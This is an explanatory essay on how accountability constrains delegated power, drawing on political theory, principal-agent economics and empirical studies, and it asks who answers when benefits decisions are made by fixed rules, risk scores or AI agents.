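# How accountability constrains delegated authority, and what happens when decisions are automated

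## Delegation, accountability and arbitrary power: the basic ideas

Delegation means giving another person or body a power to use on one's behalf. Accountability means making the recipient answer for how it used that power. Government and much of business rely on both. Voters elect representatives, shareholders appoint directors, and clients authorise lawyers to settle claims, and those who delegate keep some means of asking afterwards what was done and why. Software now makes or shapes many of the decisions that officials and managers used to make alone, which raises the question of who answers for those decisions.

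Suppose Parliament passes a law that lets a benefits office stop payments to unemployed claimants who miss required appointments without a reasonable excuse. Parliament is the principal, the body that hands over a power for another body to use on its behalf. The office is the agent, the body that uses the power. Its mandate is the scope and purpose of that power, which here is to stop payments for missed appointments in order to get people back into work. The office may not stop payments to save money before the budget year ends, or to punish a claimant who complained to a newspaper. Its discretion is the room for choice left by the words "may" and "reasonable excuse" in the law. The claimant is the affected person, the one subject to the decision. A forum is anyone with the right to demand an account of the decision, such as a minister, a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a court.

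Parliament cannot watch every interview in the office, so the office can serve its own ends unseen, a problem economists call moral hazard. Much of the practical case for accountability rests on the hope that the office will act differently if it expects to be reviewed later.

### What counts as accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders in his realm to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Bovens points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that authorities now account to citizens instead. The word has also become a term of general praise. Melvin Dubnick surveyed bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006 and found 50 to 70 in each two-year term with "accountability" in the title, most of which hardly used the word again. In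 *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens cites that survey and distinguishes two uses of the word. People who call an official "accountable" often mean a virtue, a willingness to act openly and fairly, and they disagree about what it consists of. Accountability can also mean a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call the official to account, and an observer can check whether such an arrangement exists.

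Bovens's 2007 definition is of the mechanism. Accountability is "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and judge, and "the actor may face consequences". He breaks this into seven elements, and an arrangement needs all of them:

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be one official or the whole benefits office, and the forum can be a person (a superior, a journalist) or an institution (a court, an audit office).
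2. The actor has an obligation to come forward. The obligation can be formal, like a summons to a parliamentary committee, or informal, like the expectation that a director will face the press.
3. The actor must explain and justify. A leaflet that tells claimants about new rules does neither.
4. What it explains is its own conduct, which may mean its spending, its fairness or its respect for the law.
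5. The forum can put questions, and so can doubt the information or the legitimacy of the conduct.
6. The forum can pass judgement. It may approve the annual accounts or condemn a policy.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Several worthy practices fail this test. The office is transparent if it publishes monthly figures on stopped payments, and a forum may find the figures useful, but no particular forum has to look at them or ask anything. Consulting claimants' groups before drafting guidance is participation. It feeds views into a policy beforehand, whereas accountability looks back at conduct, and nobody in a consultation has to justify anything or be judged. An office that softens its practice because claimants are unhappy is responsive, but it can do this without explaining itself to anyone. Bovens directed this criticism at the European Commission's White Paper on governance, which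 had offered openness and wider consultation as ways of making the European Union more accountable.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, treating it as one form of control among several. A minister who orders the office to stop fewer payments, or who cuts its budget, controls it without requiring it to explain itself. Bovens admits that the two can be hard to separate in practice, because officials who expect awkward questions adjust their plans in advance.

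### Why possible consequences are part of the definition

Scholars dispute whether the seventh element, the possibility of sanctions, is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that this possibility, even if no sanction is ever imposed, separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. On his view, a benefits office is not held to account if it only sends a yearly report to a committee that can neither act on it nor get anyone else to act.

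He nevertheless prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", for two reasons. First, in many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in getting people redress. Second, forums often judge the actor favourably and may reward them. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a minister's resignation, a veto, or the discomfort of explaining oneself on television. They can also come from somebody other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes a fault, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency.

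The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron takes a different view in *Accountability* (2014), arguing that an agent owes an account whenever the principal demands one, for whatever reason, because the agent is carrying out the principal's business. This holds even if the principal trusts the agent completely and has no thought of dismissing it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Waldron is describing what an agent owes and Bovens is looking for a test of whether an arrangement qualifies as accountability. If an office owes Parliament an account that Parliament could never act on, Waldron's view is that the office must still give it, while Bovens would say that the office is not accountable to Parliament. Bovens's version is more useful for determining what actually restrains the office.

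### The chain from voters to officials

In a parliamentary democracy, as Bovens describes it, voters delegate to representatives, who delegate most of their authority to a cabinet of ministers, who delegate in turn to civil servants or to more or less independent agencies. Accountability runs back along the same chain. Officials answer to the minister, the minister answers to parliament, and members of parliament answer to the voters at election time. Everyone between the voters and the officials who carry out the decisions is therefore both a principal and an agent. Waldron adds that the people in the middle have a duty to the principals further up the chain to hold their own agents to account.

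An exchange in New Zealand in 2026 shows a weakness in one link. A new law required some beneficiaries to reconfirm their circumstances every year, and processing delays led to wrongful suspensions of payments. The *Otago Daily Times* reported in *Another bungle over benefits* that an opposition member asked the minister, Louise Upston, whether the policy had wrongfully cut any main benefits, and she answered "No". Asked later whether the delays had caused benefits to be cut, she said "Possibly". The ministry apologised and repaid the claimants, but it could not say how many there were, because the information was in individual files. The opposition member said that Upston should explain how many people had lost payments or resign. Most of Bovens's elements are present here, but although the forum could question the minister, the ministry had no total to give it.

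Accountability faces a particular difficulty at the top of the chain, where the principal is millions of people who disagree. Thomas Hobbes concluded that "the people" cannot hold a ruler to account, because they cannot act as one body without the ruler who unites them. Waldron replies that a people, once united, may find ways of acting together that the ruler does not control. He also thinks that officials can owe an account to individual citizens as well as to the people as a whole. This individual accountability matters more to a single claimant than an election does.

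Many forums are outside the chain of delegation. Courts, ombudsmen and professional bodies delegated nothing to the benefits office, but they can call it to account. They apply different criteria, so an auditor may be satisfied with the office's spending while a court finds its decisions unlawful.

### Two kinds of accountability

Waldron's main distinction explains why a forum need not be a principal. Agent accountability is what an agent owes to whoever delegated the power. His example is an estate agent who buys a house on a client's behalf. The client may demand a full account of what the estate agent has done, judge it by any standard she chooses, and dismiss him. He has to give her the information, as far as possible in a form she can understand, rather than tell her to find it out for herself.

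Forensic accountability is a person's liability to have a tribunal assess his actions under an established norm. An example is a tyrant tried for offences against the people he ruled. The tyrant may never have been anyone's agent, and the judges do not invent the standard they apply. Waldron says that such a person is, strictly speaking, accountable to the law rather than to the tribunal. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, extends the idea beyond courtrooms to general moral standards, so that it covers a noisy neighbour who breaks no contract but owes the other residents an explanation.

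An institution can do well on one kind of accountability and badly on the other. Lechterman's example is the World Bank. Grant and Keohane (2005) reported in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that the Bank answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders judge it by agent accountability and its critics by forensic accountability, so they talk past each other. A benefits office could similarly meet every target its minister sets while claimants have nowhere to take a complaint that it treated them unlawfully.

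### Two senses of "arbitrary"

In one sense, an official uses a power arbitrarily when they go outside their mandate or its purpose. *Witnessing Arbitrariness*, a law article on the Canadian case *Roncarelli v. Duplessis*, opens with the classic statement of this idea, from Justice Rand's opinion in the case. Rand wrote that in public regulation there is "no such thing as absolute and untrammelled discretion", and that no statute may be read as granting a power for any purpose, however capricious, unless it expressly does so. An office that stops a payment because the claimant talked to a newspaper acts arbitrarily in this sense, even though the word "may" in the law gives it discretion.

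A decision can be bad without being arbitrary. Endicott (2014) makes this point in *Arbitrariness* when he criticises a ruling by the Supreme Court of India. In 2008 the Indian government allocated mobile phone spectrum first come, first served, at cheap 2001 prices, so that companies would extend coverage to the rural poor. Two judges held the policy arbitrary because an auction would have served the public interest better. Endicott objects that this reasoning makes any decision arbitrary if a different one would have achieved more, and leaves judges making telecommunications policy. He reserves the term for rule by the mere will of the rulers. A strict but honest reading of "reasonable excuse" may be poor policy and still fall well within the office's mandate.

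Power can also be arbitrary in that its holder answers to nobody, however well the holder behaves. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak. Pettit argues that the worker has latitude but speaks by permission, which the employer could withdraw at will. He warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference, meaning an unchecked power, with a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" criticizes how someone uses the power.

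Theorists also disagree about who must check power to keep it from being arbitrary. *What is arbitrary power? (2017)* sets out three positions. On the first, power is arbitrary if nothing constrains it; on the second, if the people subject to it do not control it; and on the third, if nothing forces it to follow their interests. The power of an office that answers faithfully to its minister, and to no one else, might be arbitrary on the second position but not on the first.

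In ordinary cases, one sense of "arbitrary" can apply without the other. If an official stops a payment out of spite and a tribunal reverses the decision a week later, the official has gone outside the mandate, but the power was answerable. An office may decide every case fairly for years and still hold an arbitrary power if it faces no appeals, no auditor and no scrutiny from parliament.

### Three kinds of automated decision

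An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely settles. The benefits office might use software in at least three ways, each of which delegates something different. In each case the office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system for its own decisions, and the developer is whoever built the system.

The simplest form of automation is a fixed rule, such as a program that stops a payment when an officer records a missed requirement. The office hands over only the task of applying the rule, and the program exercises no discretion because the people who wrote the rule made every choice in advance. This is a problem when the law requires discretion. In Australia, under a framework that dates from 2018, job seekers who persistently miss required activities without a reasonable excuse can have their income support suspended, reduced or cancelled. The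 Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) is subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". An Act of April 2022 had required officials to use discretion, based on individual circumstances, before they reduced or cancelled a payment. According to Information Age, in *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits*, the system went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and the Ombudsman found that the decision-makers had not exercised discretion either. Those cancellations fell outside the mandate without any ill will on anyone's part.

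A statistical risk score, by contrast, comes from a model trained on past cases. It estimates how likely each claim is to contain an error, and staff look at the claims with the highest scores. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine-learning model like this to help select claims for review. The department says that its staff will always make the decision on the claim itself, but it is handing over much of the choice of whom to examine. A review can be stressful even for someone whose claim is correct. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, though this figure covers reviews in general, not the new model. The department also says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential, so claimants may not learn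 why they were selected.

An AI agent would take over far more. It is software built on an AI model, and it chooses its own steps towards a goal it is given. In the benefits office, it might read the claimant's file, request records from an employer, decide that a doctor's letter is unconvincing, stop the payment and send the notice. The office would be handing over the work of gathering evidence, judging what it shows and acting on it, including the discretion in "reasonable excuse". Lechterman observes that anyone who delegates tasks to autonomous machines gives up some control over outcomes, and that this is also why the machines are useful, because they find routes that nobody had thought of.

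An office that uses such a system is still the accountable party under Bovens's definition, in which the actor is a person or an organisation with an obligation to explain itself. An AI agent can produce a fluent justification on request, but it has taken on no such obligation. The office has, and a minister can reorganise it or a court can overrule it. Lechterman reports an argument by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that AI can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deletion is a consequence of a kind, but Bovens's definition also requires the obligation to explain.

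## How the prospect of review changes an agent's behaviour

Economists use the principal-agent model to study whether agents who expect a review behave differently. The model assumes that the agent has their own aims and knows things that the principal does not. The principal may not know what the agent does. Economists call this hidden action, and it gives rise to moral hazard. Parliament can count the payments that the benefits office stopped last year, but it cannot see whether an officer read a claimant's medical letter before stopping her payments. The principal may also not know what the agent is like, which economists call hidden type. A minister who appoints a new head of the office cannot be sure whether the candidate is careful.

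Review can give officers a reason to read the letter, if they expect somebody to check the file. It can also give the minister a record of past decisions, which helps in deciding whether to keep the head of the office.

### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, asked why a manager who owns only part of a company runs it less profitably than a sole owner would. Their answer was that the manager and the outside owners want different things, and that keeping the manager in line is expensive. They divided the costs of such a relationship, which they called agency costs, into three parts:

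- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on limiting the agent's misconduct. They include the cost of watching the agent, and also of budget limits, pay policies and operating rules.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, for example by guaranteeing compensation if the agent causes harm.
- Residual loss is the money value of the harm that remains because the agent still decides differently from how the principal would wish. It is the agency loss that survives all the monitoring.

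Suppose that wrongly stopped payments would do £100,000 of harm a year if nobody checked the benefits office. One audit costs £20,000 and reduces the harm to £50,000. A second costs another £20,000 but reduces the harm only to £40,000. Harm and audit fees together come to £100,000 with no audit, £70,000 with one and £80,000 with two. Parliament does best to pay for one audit and accept £50,000 of harm. A principal who monitors sensibly will therefore still suffer some misuse.

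Agents sometimes volunteer for review to show that they can be trusted, which is a form of bonding. Jensen and Meckling use bonding to explain why managers publish accounts without being forced to and hire outside auditors to vouch for those accounts. Investors pay less for a company's shares if they expect its manager to cheat, so honest managers gain if they can prove their honesty.

Their sum includes only the costs to the principal and the agent. A claimant who loses her payment by mistake has no contract with the office, and her loss is included only to the extent that Parliament cares about it.

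### When misuse stops paying

A simple condition shows how much review it takes to change an agent's mind. Suppose that an official can gain b by misusing a power. A forum detects misuse with probability p, and then imposes a sanction that costs the official S. On average, misuse brings the official b minus p × S, while compliance brings nothing extra. An official who cares only about the average result complies when

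b ≤ p × S.

Suppose an official gains b = 10 from misusing authority and faces a sanction of S = 40 if the forum detects it. If the forum detects one misuse in five, p is 0.2 and the expected sanction is 8, so misuse leaves the official 2 better off on average. If p rises to 0.3, the expected sanction is 12 and the official complies. The official's choice changes at p = 0.25, so a forum could quadruple its detection rate from 0.05 to 0.2 without changing this official's behaviour, although it would deter others who had less to gain.

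The forum could instead leave p at 0.2 and raise the sanction to 50, which would make the two sides of the condition equal. It could also keep the sanction at 40 and make the official hand back the 10, so that an official who is caught would lose 50 in total.

Harsher penalties can replace frequent inspections only up to a point, although raising a penalty usually costs less than inspecting more often. Holmström (1979) notes in *Moral hazard and observability* that even a tiny chance of inspection is enough to deter an agent if the inspection shows exactly what the agent did and penalties can be high. But officials have only so much to lose, and a threat to ruin them over a small offence has no effect if they doubt that the forum would carry it out.

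Wrongful sanctions also weaken the threat, because someone who may be punished either way has less reason to comply. If the forum sanctions compliant officials with probability q, their expected sanction is q × S, and the condition becomes b ≤ (p − q) × S. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.1, the right-hand side falls from 12 to 8, and officials again gain more from misuse than from compliance. A forum can therefore improve compliance by wrongly sanctioning fewer officials, even if it catches no more offenders.

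The condition leaves out a lot. Many officials comply because they think they should, and some would avoid even a small risk of disgrace. The condition also assumes that the agent has something to lose, and people disagree about whether software can.

### Elections as a form of review

Voters cannot fine a politician, but they can vote for somebody else. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, worked out how much control this gives them. His voters ignore campaign promises, because nothing obliges the winner to keep them, and look only at results. Each term of office has four steps:

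1. The incumbent learns how favourable conditions are. Ferejohn calls this θ (theta), and a higher θ means that the same effort achieves more. Voters never see it.
2. The incumbent chooses how much effort to make. Effort is costly to the incumbent.
3. Voters see the performance, which is effort multiplied by θ. They cannot tell hard work from good luck.
4. Voters re-elect the incumbent if performance reaches a target, K. Otherwise they elect a replacement, who is identical in ability and aims.

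An incumbent who wants to stay has to make an effort of K/θ. If K is 1, the required effort is 2 when θ is 0.5 and 10 when θ is 0.1. Any more would be wasted, since reaching the target is enough. If each unit of effort lowers the incumbent's payoff by one unit, the incumbent makes the effort only if K/θ is at most the discounted value of office. This is the value of the future benefits of staying, marked down because they come later. When conditions are worse than that, the incumbent makes no effort and accepts defeat.

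Voters must choose K. In a simplified case, the discounted value of office is fixed at 2, and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The incumbent makes the effort when K/θ ≤ 2, that is, when θ ≥ K/2, which has probability 1 − K/2. Voters get K when the incumbent makes the effort and nothing otherwise, so on average they get K × (1 − K/2).

| Target K | Lowest θ at which the incumbent makes the effort | Share of states with effort | Average performance |
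|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The best target is 1, and the incumbent still shirks in half of all states. A lower target would produce effort more often but less performance each time, while a higher one would lead more incumbents to give up. Doubling the value of office to 4 raises the best target to 2 and average performance to 1, but the incumbent still shirks half the time. A more valuable office therefore lets voters demand more of the incumbent, but it doesn't make the incumbent more likely to try.

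In Ferejohn's full model, the value of office is endogenous. It depends on the targets voters set, because a job is worth less to someone who will face demanding targets and probably lose it. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment with the same title as Ferejohn's paper, found that he ignored this effect when he calculated the best target. He therefore concluded that voters should set the same target every term.

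With the error corrected, voters do better to start with a high target and relax it over time. Gieczewski and Li solved a case in which θ is uniform, each unit of effort costs one unit, and a defeated politician never returns. The share of states in which the incumbent shirks starts at one half, falls to about 0.38 in the second period, and then declines gradually towards 0.318. Incumbents work to keep the office now because they expect it to be easier later. On this model, voters who seem to be losing interest in holding politicians to account could be keeping their side of a bargain that got more work out of those politicians earlier.

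Ferejohn also found that voters have less control when defeated politicians are likely to return to office, as they are when two parties take turns in government, because politicians then have less to lose from being voted out. Gieczewski and Li confirm this under some further assumptions.

### Which evidence should count

Ferejohn's voters judge by only one number, while an auditor or a court can often find out more. Holmström showed in 1979 that an extra signal is worth including in a contract if and only if it gives the principal information about the agent's action that the result itself does not. This is known as the informativeness principle.

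In symbols, call the result x, the extra signal y and the agent's action a. The signal is useless when the joint probability of x and y, given a, can be split into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a).

The action appears only in the second factor, which does not contain y. Once the principal knows x, the chance of any particular y is the same whatever the agent did, so y cannot help the principal tell one action from another. If the formula cannot be split in this way, y provides further information about the action, and a contract that uses y can make both sides better off.

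Holmström's own example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns start in a component he does not look after. If the owner can find out which component failed, the repairman should get more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives a second example, from burglary insurance. If a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes, only the fact that a burglary happened is evidence about the precautions. The householder should therefore bear a fixed amount of the loss from any burglary, and the insurer should pay the rest, however large.

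A useful signal can concern the agent's luck as well as effort. If errors at the benefits office double in a year when the biggest local employer closes, the closure makes overwork a more likely explanation for the errors. A fair forum would take it into account, even though it isn't direct evidence of how carefully officers worked. Comparing the office with others that faced the same conditions helps in a similar way.

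Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing. The principle does not establish how much, so a principal still has to weigh the value of information against its cost. Holmström mentions that a principal can reduce this cost by investigating only when the result is bad or by investigating at random. Forums use both methods, since complaints usually start with a bad result and inspectors make spot checks.

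The result also depends on the agent disliking risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk. Such an agent could in effect rent the business for a fixed sum, keeping whatever it earned and bearing every loss, and would then have all the incentive needed. This arrangement is not available to officials, such as those who run a benefits office. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) refines Holmström's condition to cover agents who are tempted to make large changes in their conduct as well as small ones.

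In the lecture, Holmström discusses an odd feature of the model, which is that the principal penalises agents who did what was asked of them. The principal designs the contract so that the agent will work hard, and therefore knows before seeing any result that the agent did. A bad result must be bad luck, but the principal still has to reduce the agent's pay, because an agent who expected to be excused would stop working.

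### Punishing conduct and choosing people

Ferejohn's voters are in a similar position. Every politician in the model is the same, so voters gain nothing next term by removing one who missed the target. Maskin and Tirole (2004) point out in *The Politician and the Judge* that such voters do not care who wins, so they discipline the incumbent only if they happen to re-elect those who meet the target and remove those who miss it.

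Real voters usually believe that some candidates are better than others, so they can also use the record to judge who would perform best in office. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, distinguishes sanctioning poor performance from selecting good types, and the two can require opposite votes. Suppose a mayor whom everybody knows to be competent misses her target because a flood wrecks her budget. Voters should remove her if they want to keep the threat of removal credible, but keep her if they want the best mayor for the next four years. If she expects them to keep her, she has less reason to try to meet the target.

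When sanctions work, they can also make it harder to select good officials. Suppose half of all officials are good, and that good officials meet their targets 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent. An official who meets the target then has a two-thirds chance of being good, and one who misses it has a one-quarter chance. Now suppose that fear of dismissal makes the bad officials work as hard as the good ones, so that they also succeed 80 per cent of the time. The public gets better performance but can no longer use the record to distinguish good officials from bad, and it may find out which are which only when the threat of dismissal is gone.

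Voters lose control over an official who cannot serve again. In Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973), which preceded Ferejohn's model, politicians know which term will be their last, and voters have no control over them during it. Voters who foresee this would not elect anyone to a last term. That makes the term before it the last, and the same reasoning then rules out every earlier term. Ferejohn lists possible remedies. Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested that officials who misbehave at the end should lose a pension or a sum of money deposited in advance. Barro suggested that political parties could reward good conduct with later appointments.

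Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can run for the next term. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared corruption among first-term and second-term mayors, using federal audit reports on nearly 500 municipalities. The government had picked the municipalities by public lottery, so a mayor's honesty could not have influenced the choice. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less than those who could not.

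First-term and second-term mayors might have differed in other ways. Second-term mayors have already won twice and have more experience, possibly including experience of stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared them with only those first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and still found less corruption among the first-term mayors, who had another election ahead of them. If elections had mainly removed dishonest mayors, the second-term group should have been less corrupt. In this setting, the incentive to behave well evidently outweighed any such selection.

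Ferraz and Finan found a bigger difference in places where the courts were less likely to punish corruption. This fits the compliance condition. If the courts have already made stealing unprofitable, the risk of losing an election adds little, but where the courts are weak, that risk may be the only sanction a mayor takes seriously. Even so, mayors who could run again still misappropriated roughly three quarters as much as those who could not.

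### When agents work for the measure

In the models so far, the agent does one thing and the principal wants more of it. Most jobs involve several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991, and Holmström explains their argument in his lecture.

A benefits officer might divide the day between deciding claims, which a manager can count, and reading the evidence, which is hard to assess from outside. If the manager rewards the number of decisions, the officer loses more rewards for each hour spent reading and so reads less, though the manager may have meant only to speed up the decisions.

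One remedy is to reward careful reading, however poor the measure. Another is to reward speed less, so that the officer gives up less by reading carefully. If the two tasks compete only for time, and both are essential, the manager has to reward them equally, or the officer will drop the one that pays less. Because the measure of reading is unreliable, a large reward for it would make the officer's pay depend heavily on luck, so both rewards have to be small. If the manager cannot measure reading at all, it is best to reward neither task. Officers will still do some work, as long as they do not mind a moderate amount of it. This helps explain why most employees receive a fixed wage, even in jobs where a firm could easily count part of what they do.

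A measure can also reward something worthless. At the American bank Wells Fargo, branch managers earned bonuses for selling extra products to existing customers, and the bank checked their figures daily. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. According to figures Holmström cites, the accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, while the penalties came to $185 million. Thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned, and the chief executive eventually resigned too.

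Holmström's other example is the public school system in Atlanta, where the authorities judged teachers by test scores. An investigation of the 2009 tests found cheating in 44 of 56 schools and identified 178 teachers and principals who had corrected pupils' answers. In 2015 a court convicted 11 teachers of racketeering. Holmström thinks outright cheating matters less in the debate about testing than teaching to the test, which breaks no rule and is harder to detect.

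These cases involve pay and jobs, but a forum's questions can create the same distortion. If a parliamentary committee asks the benefits office every month about its backlog but never about its mistakes, the office has good reason to work faster and check less.

### When an agent has several principals

An office might answer to a committee that demands speed, a finance ministry that demands savings and an ombudsman who demands more careful decisions. Each demand may be reasonable, but the office cannot fully meet all of them. It can also use one demand as an excuse for failing to meet another, and each of the three bodies may leave the checking to the others.

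Ferejohn's model contains an extreme version of this. Each voter receives a separate share of what the government produces and decides how much to demand for supporting the incumbent. If there are three voters and each demands 5, the incumbent satisfies only two of them, because two votes are enough to win, and the third gets nothing. That voter would do better to ask for 4 and join the majority, but then another voter is left out and asks for 3. The demands keep falling until every voter demands nothing and the incumbent makes no effort at all. A challenger cannot help the voters by offering more, because nothing would make the challenger keep the promise after winning.

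Voters regain control if they agree to judge the incumbent by total output rather than by their own shares, because they then act like the single voter in the simpler model. Agreeing on a measure of total output and sticking to it is difficult, since the incumbent will try to win over some voters with favours. The same reasoning suggests that forums with a common standard will control an office better than forums that each press for their own priority.

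### When agents do what is popular

Even a single principal with a clear aim can cause problems if it knows less than the agent. Maskin and Tirole study an official who must choose between two policies and knows which is better for the public. The public has only an opinion, which is right more often than not. Some officials share the public's aims, but the public cannot tell which ones. Officials want to leave what they consider a good legacy and to stay in office.

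If an official strongly wants to stay in office, and voters will not learn how the policy turned out before they vote, the official picks the popular policy regardless of the facts. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. It removes the main reason for delegating the decision to someone better informed than the voters.

Suppose the popular policy is right 70 per cent of the time. An official who panders by choosing that policy is right equally often, as a referendum would be. An official with secure tenure, whom Maskin and Tirole call a "judge" even outside the courts, does what they think best. If 80 per cent of these officials share the public's aims, and the rest always want the worse policy, they get 80 per cent of decisions right and do better than the panderers. If only 60 per cent share the public's aims, the panderers do better. Whether accountability improves decisions therefore depends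 on how much the public knows and how far it can trust the people it appoints.

If voters are likely enough to discover before the election whether a policy worked, officials choose the right one, because that is then the way to keep their jobs. When a decision takes costly research to get right, an elected official has less reason to pay for that research, since the results might point to an unpopular choice. Maskin and Tirole therefore conclude that highly technical decisions are best left to officials who do not face re-election.

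Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts analysed a related case in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). Their incumbent wants to look competent, while the incumbent in Maskin and Tirole's model wants to appear to share the voters' aims. In their model, an incumbent who has better information than the public is most tempted to follow public opinion anyway when the race is close and voters probably won't see the results before they vote. An incumbent who is far ahead or far behind has less to gain from doing so.

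Judges in many American states must stand in elections, and there is some evidence that this affects their courts. Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, in a study cited by Maskin and Tirole, found that workers file more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges stand for re-election. Besley and Payne attribute this to the judges' incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes an elected judge.

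In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied the prison sentences given by Pennsylvania trial judges, who serve ten-year terms before voters decide whether to retain them. Huber and Gordon reasoned that voters know little about most sentences and are more likely to hear about one that was too lenient than one that was too harsh. A released prisoner who commits another crime makes the news, while a prisoner who serves two years too many usually does not. They therefore predicted that judges who want to keep their jobs would become harsher as the vote approaches.

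Huber and Gordon examined 22,095 cases of aggravated assault, rape and robbery from the 1990s and found that judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached. They attributed between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect. Spread evenly over all the cases, that would be 30 to 45 extra days per defendant, though the extra time fell mainly on those whose judge would soon face the voters.

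How long a robber deserves to spend in prison does not depend on when the judge next faces election. The figures cannot show which sentences were right, though, and somebody who thinks judges are normally too lenient might welcome longer sentences.

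## Why answering for power makes it less arbitrary

As with the Pennsylvania judges, accountability can constrain officials without making their decisions any less arbitrary. Political writers have nevertheless defended it for centuries as a protection against arbitrary power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who delegate a power do so for a purpose and within some scope.
2. An agent who uses the power outside its scope, or against its purpose, abuses it.
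3. An agent who must explain its conduct to a forum, accept the forum's judgement and face consequences cannot use the power merely at will.
4. Accountability therefore reduces the arbitrary use of power.

Premise 1 is mostly factual, since one can usually look up the purpose of a power in a statute or contract. But purposes can be vague or change over time. Grant and Keohane note that the World Bank's founders designed it in 1946 to help with postwar reconstruction, private foreign investment and trade, and mentioned less developed countries only in a subordinate clause. The Bank later described poverty reduction as the overarching goal of its work. The premise is also false of power that nobody delegated. Powerful states and multinational companies affect people all over the world without authorisation from anyone who represents those people. Critics of such power have to appeal to general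 law or morality instead of a mandate.

Premise 2 is normative. Suppose the benefits office stops some payments without good cause and gives the savings to a children's hospital. Further facts about the money cannot settle whether that was an abuse. Someone who thinks good results excuse everything will say it was not.

Premise 3 can be read as an empirical claim or a conceptual one. The empirical claim is that agents who expect a review will misuse their power less often, which supports the conclusion that there will be fewer arbitrary decisions. This holds only if the sanction they expect outweighs what they would gain. Corruption was lower among Brazilian mayors who could run for re-election, which is some evidence that the sanction is sometimes large enough. The conceptual claim is that once a tribunal can reverse an office's decisions, the office no longer has the last word, even if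 its officers go on deciding exactly as before. This supports the conclusion that the power itself is less arbitrary.

To get from premise 3 to the conclusion, the argument needs a further premise, that the forum judges the agent by the scope and purpose of the power. An officer who fears a bad-tempered director cannot act at will, but he acts on the director's will instead of his own. Voters who reward a judge for harshness may not be considering the scope and purpose of the judge's power either. Several of the objections below attack this unstated premise.

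### Locke and the *Federalist*

Premises 1 and 2 are familiar from John Locke, whose *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) defines political power as a right to make and enforce laws "only for the public good". Locke adds in section 99 that people who unite into a community give up to the majority the power "necessary to the ends for which they unite". On this view, the purpose limits the grant of power from the beginning, so a ruler who exceeds the grant is using power that nobody gave.

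Officeholders violate their trust if they act beyond the authority of their office or against its purposes, a test of abuse for which Grant and Keohane cite sections 149 and 151 of the treatise. Power belongs to the office, not the person who holds it, and nobody can claim authority over others because of wealth, birth or superior force.

Alexander Hamilton states Premise 3 clearly in *The Federalist 70* (1788), one of the essays that he, James Madison and John Jay published to win support for the proposed Constitution of the United States. Hamilton defends giving executive power to a single president, against those who wanted several magistrates or a council whose consent the president would need. He says the "two greatest securities" people can have for the faithful use of a power they delegate are the restraint of public opinion and the opportunity to discover misconduct clearly and easily,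 so that they can remove or punish whoever committed it.

Hamilton argues that both securities fail when several people share a decision. A president with a council can always claim that the council overruled him, and few citizens will take the trouble to find out whether it did. His example is New York, where the governor shared only the power to appoint officials with a council. After scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell who was responsible. Hamilton gives no particulars, out of "tenderness to individuals", so the example illustrates his point but is weak evidence for it.

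He also thinks that public censure matters more than legal punishment, especially for elected officials, because people in office more often show themselves unworthy of trust than commit a crime.

### Accountability compared with checks and balances

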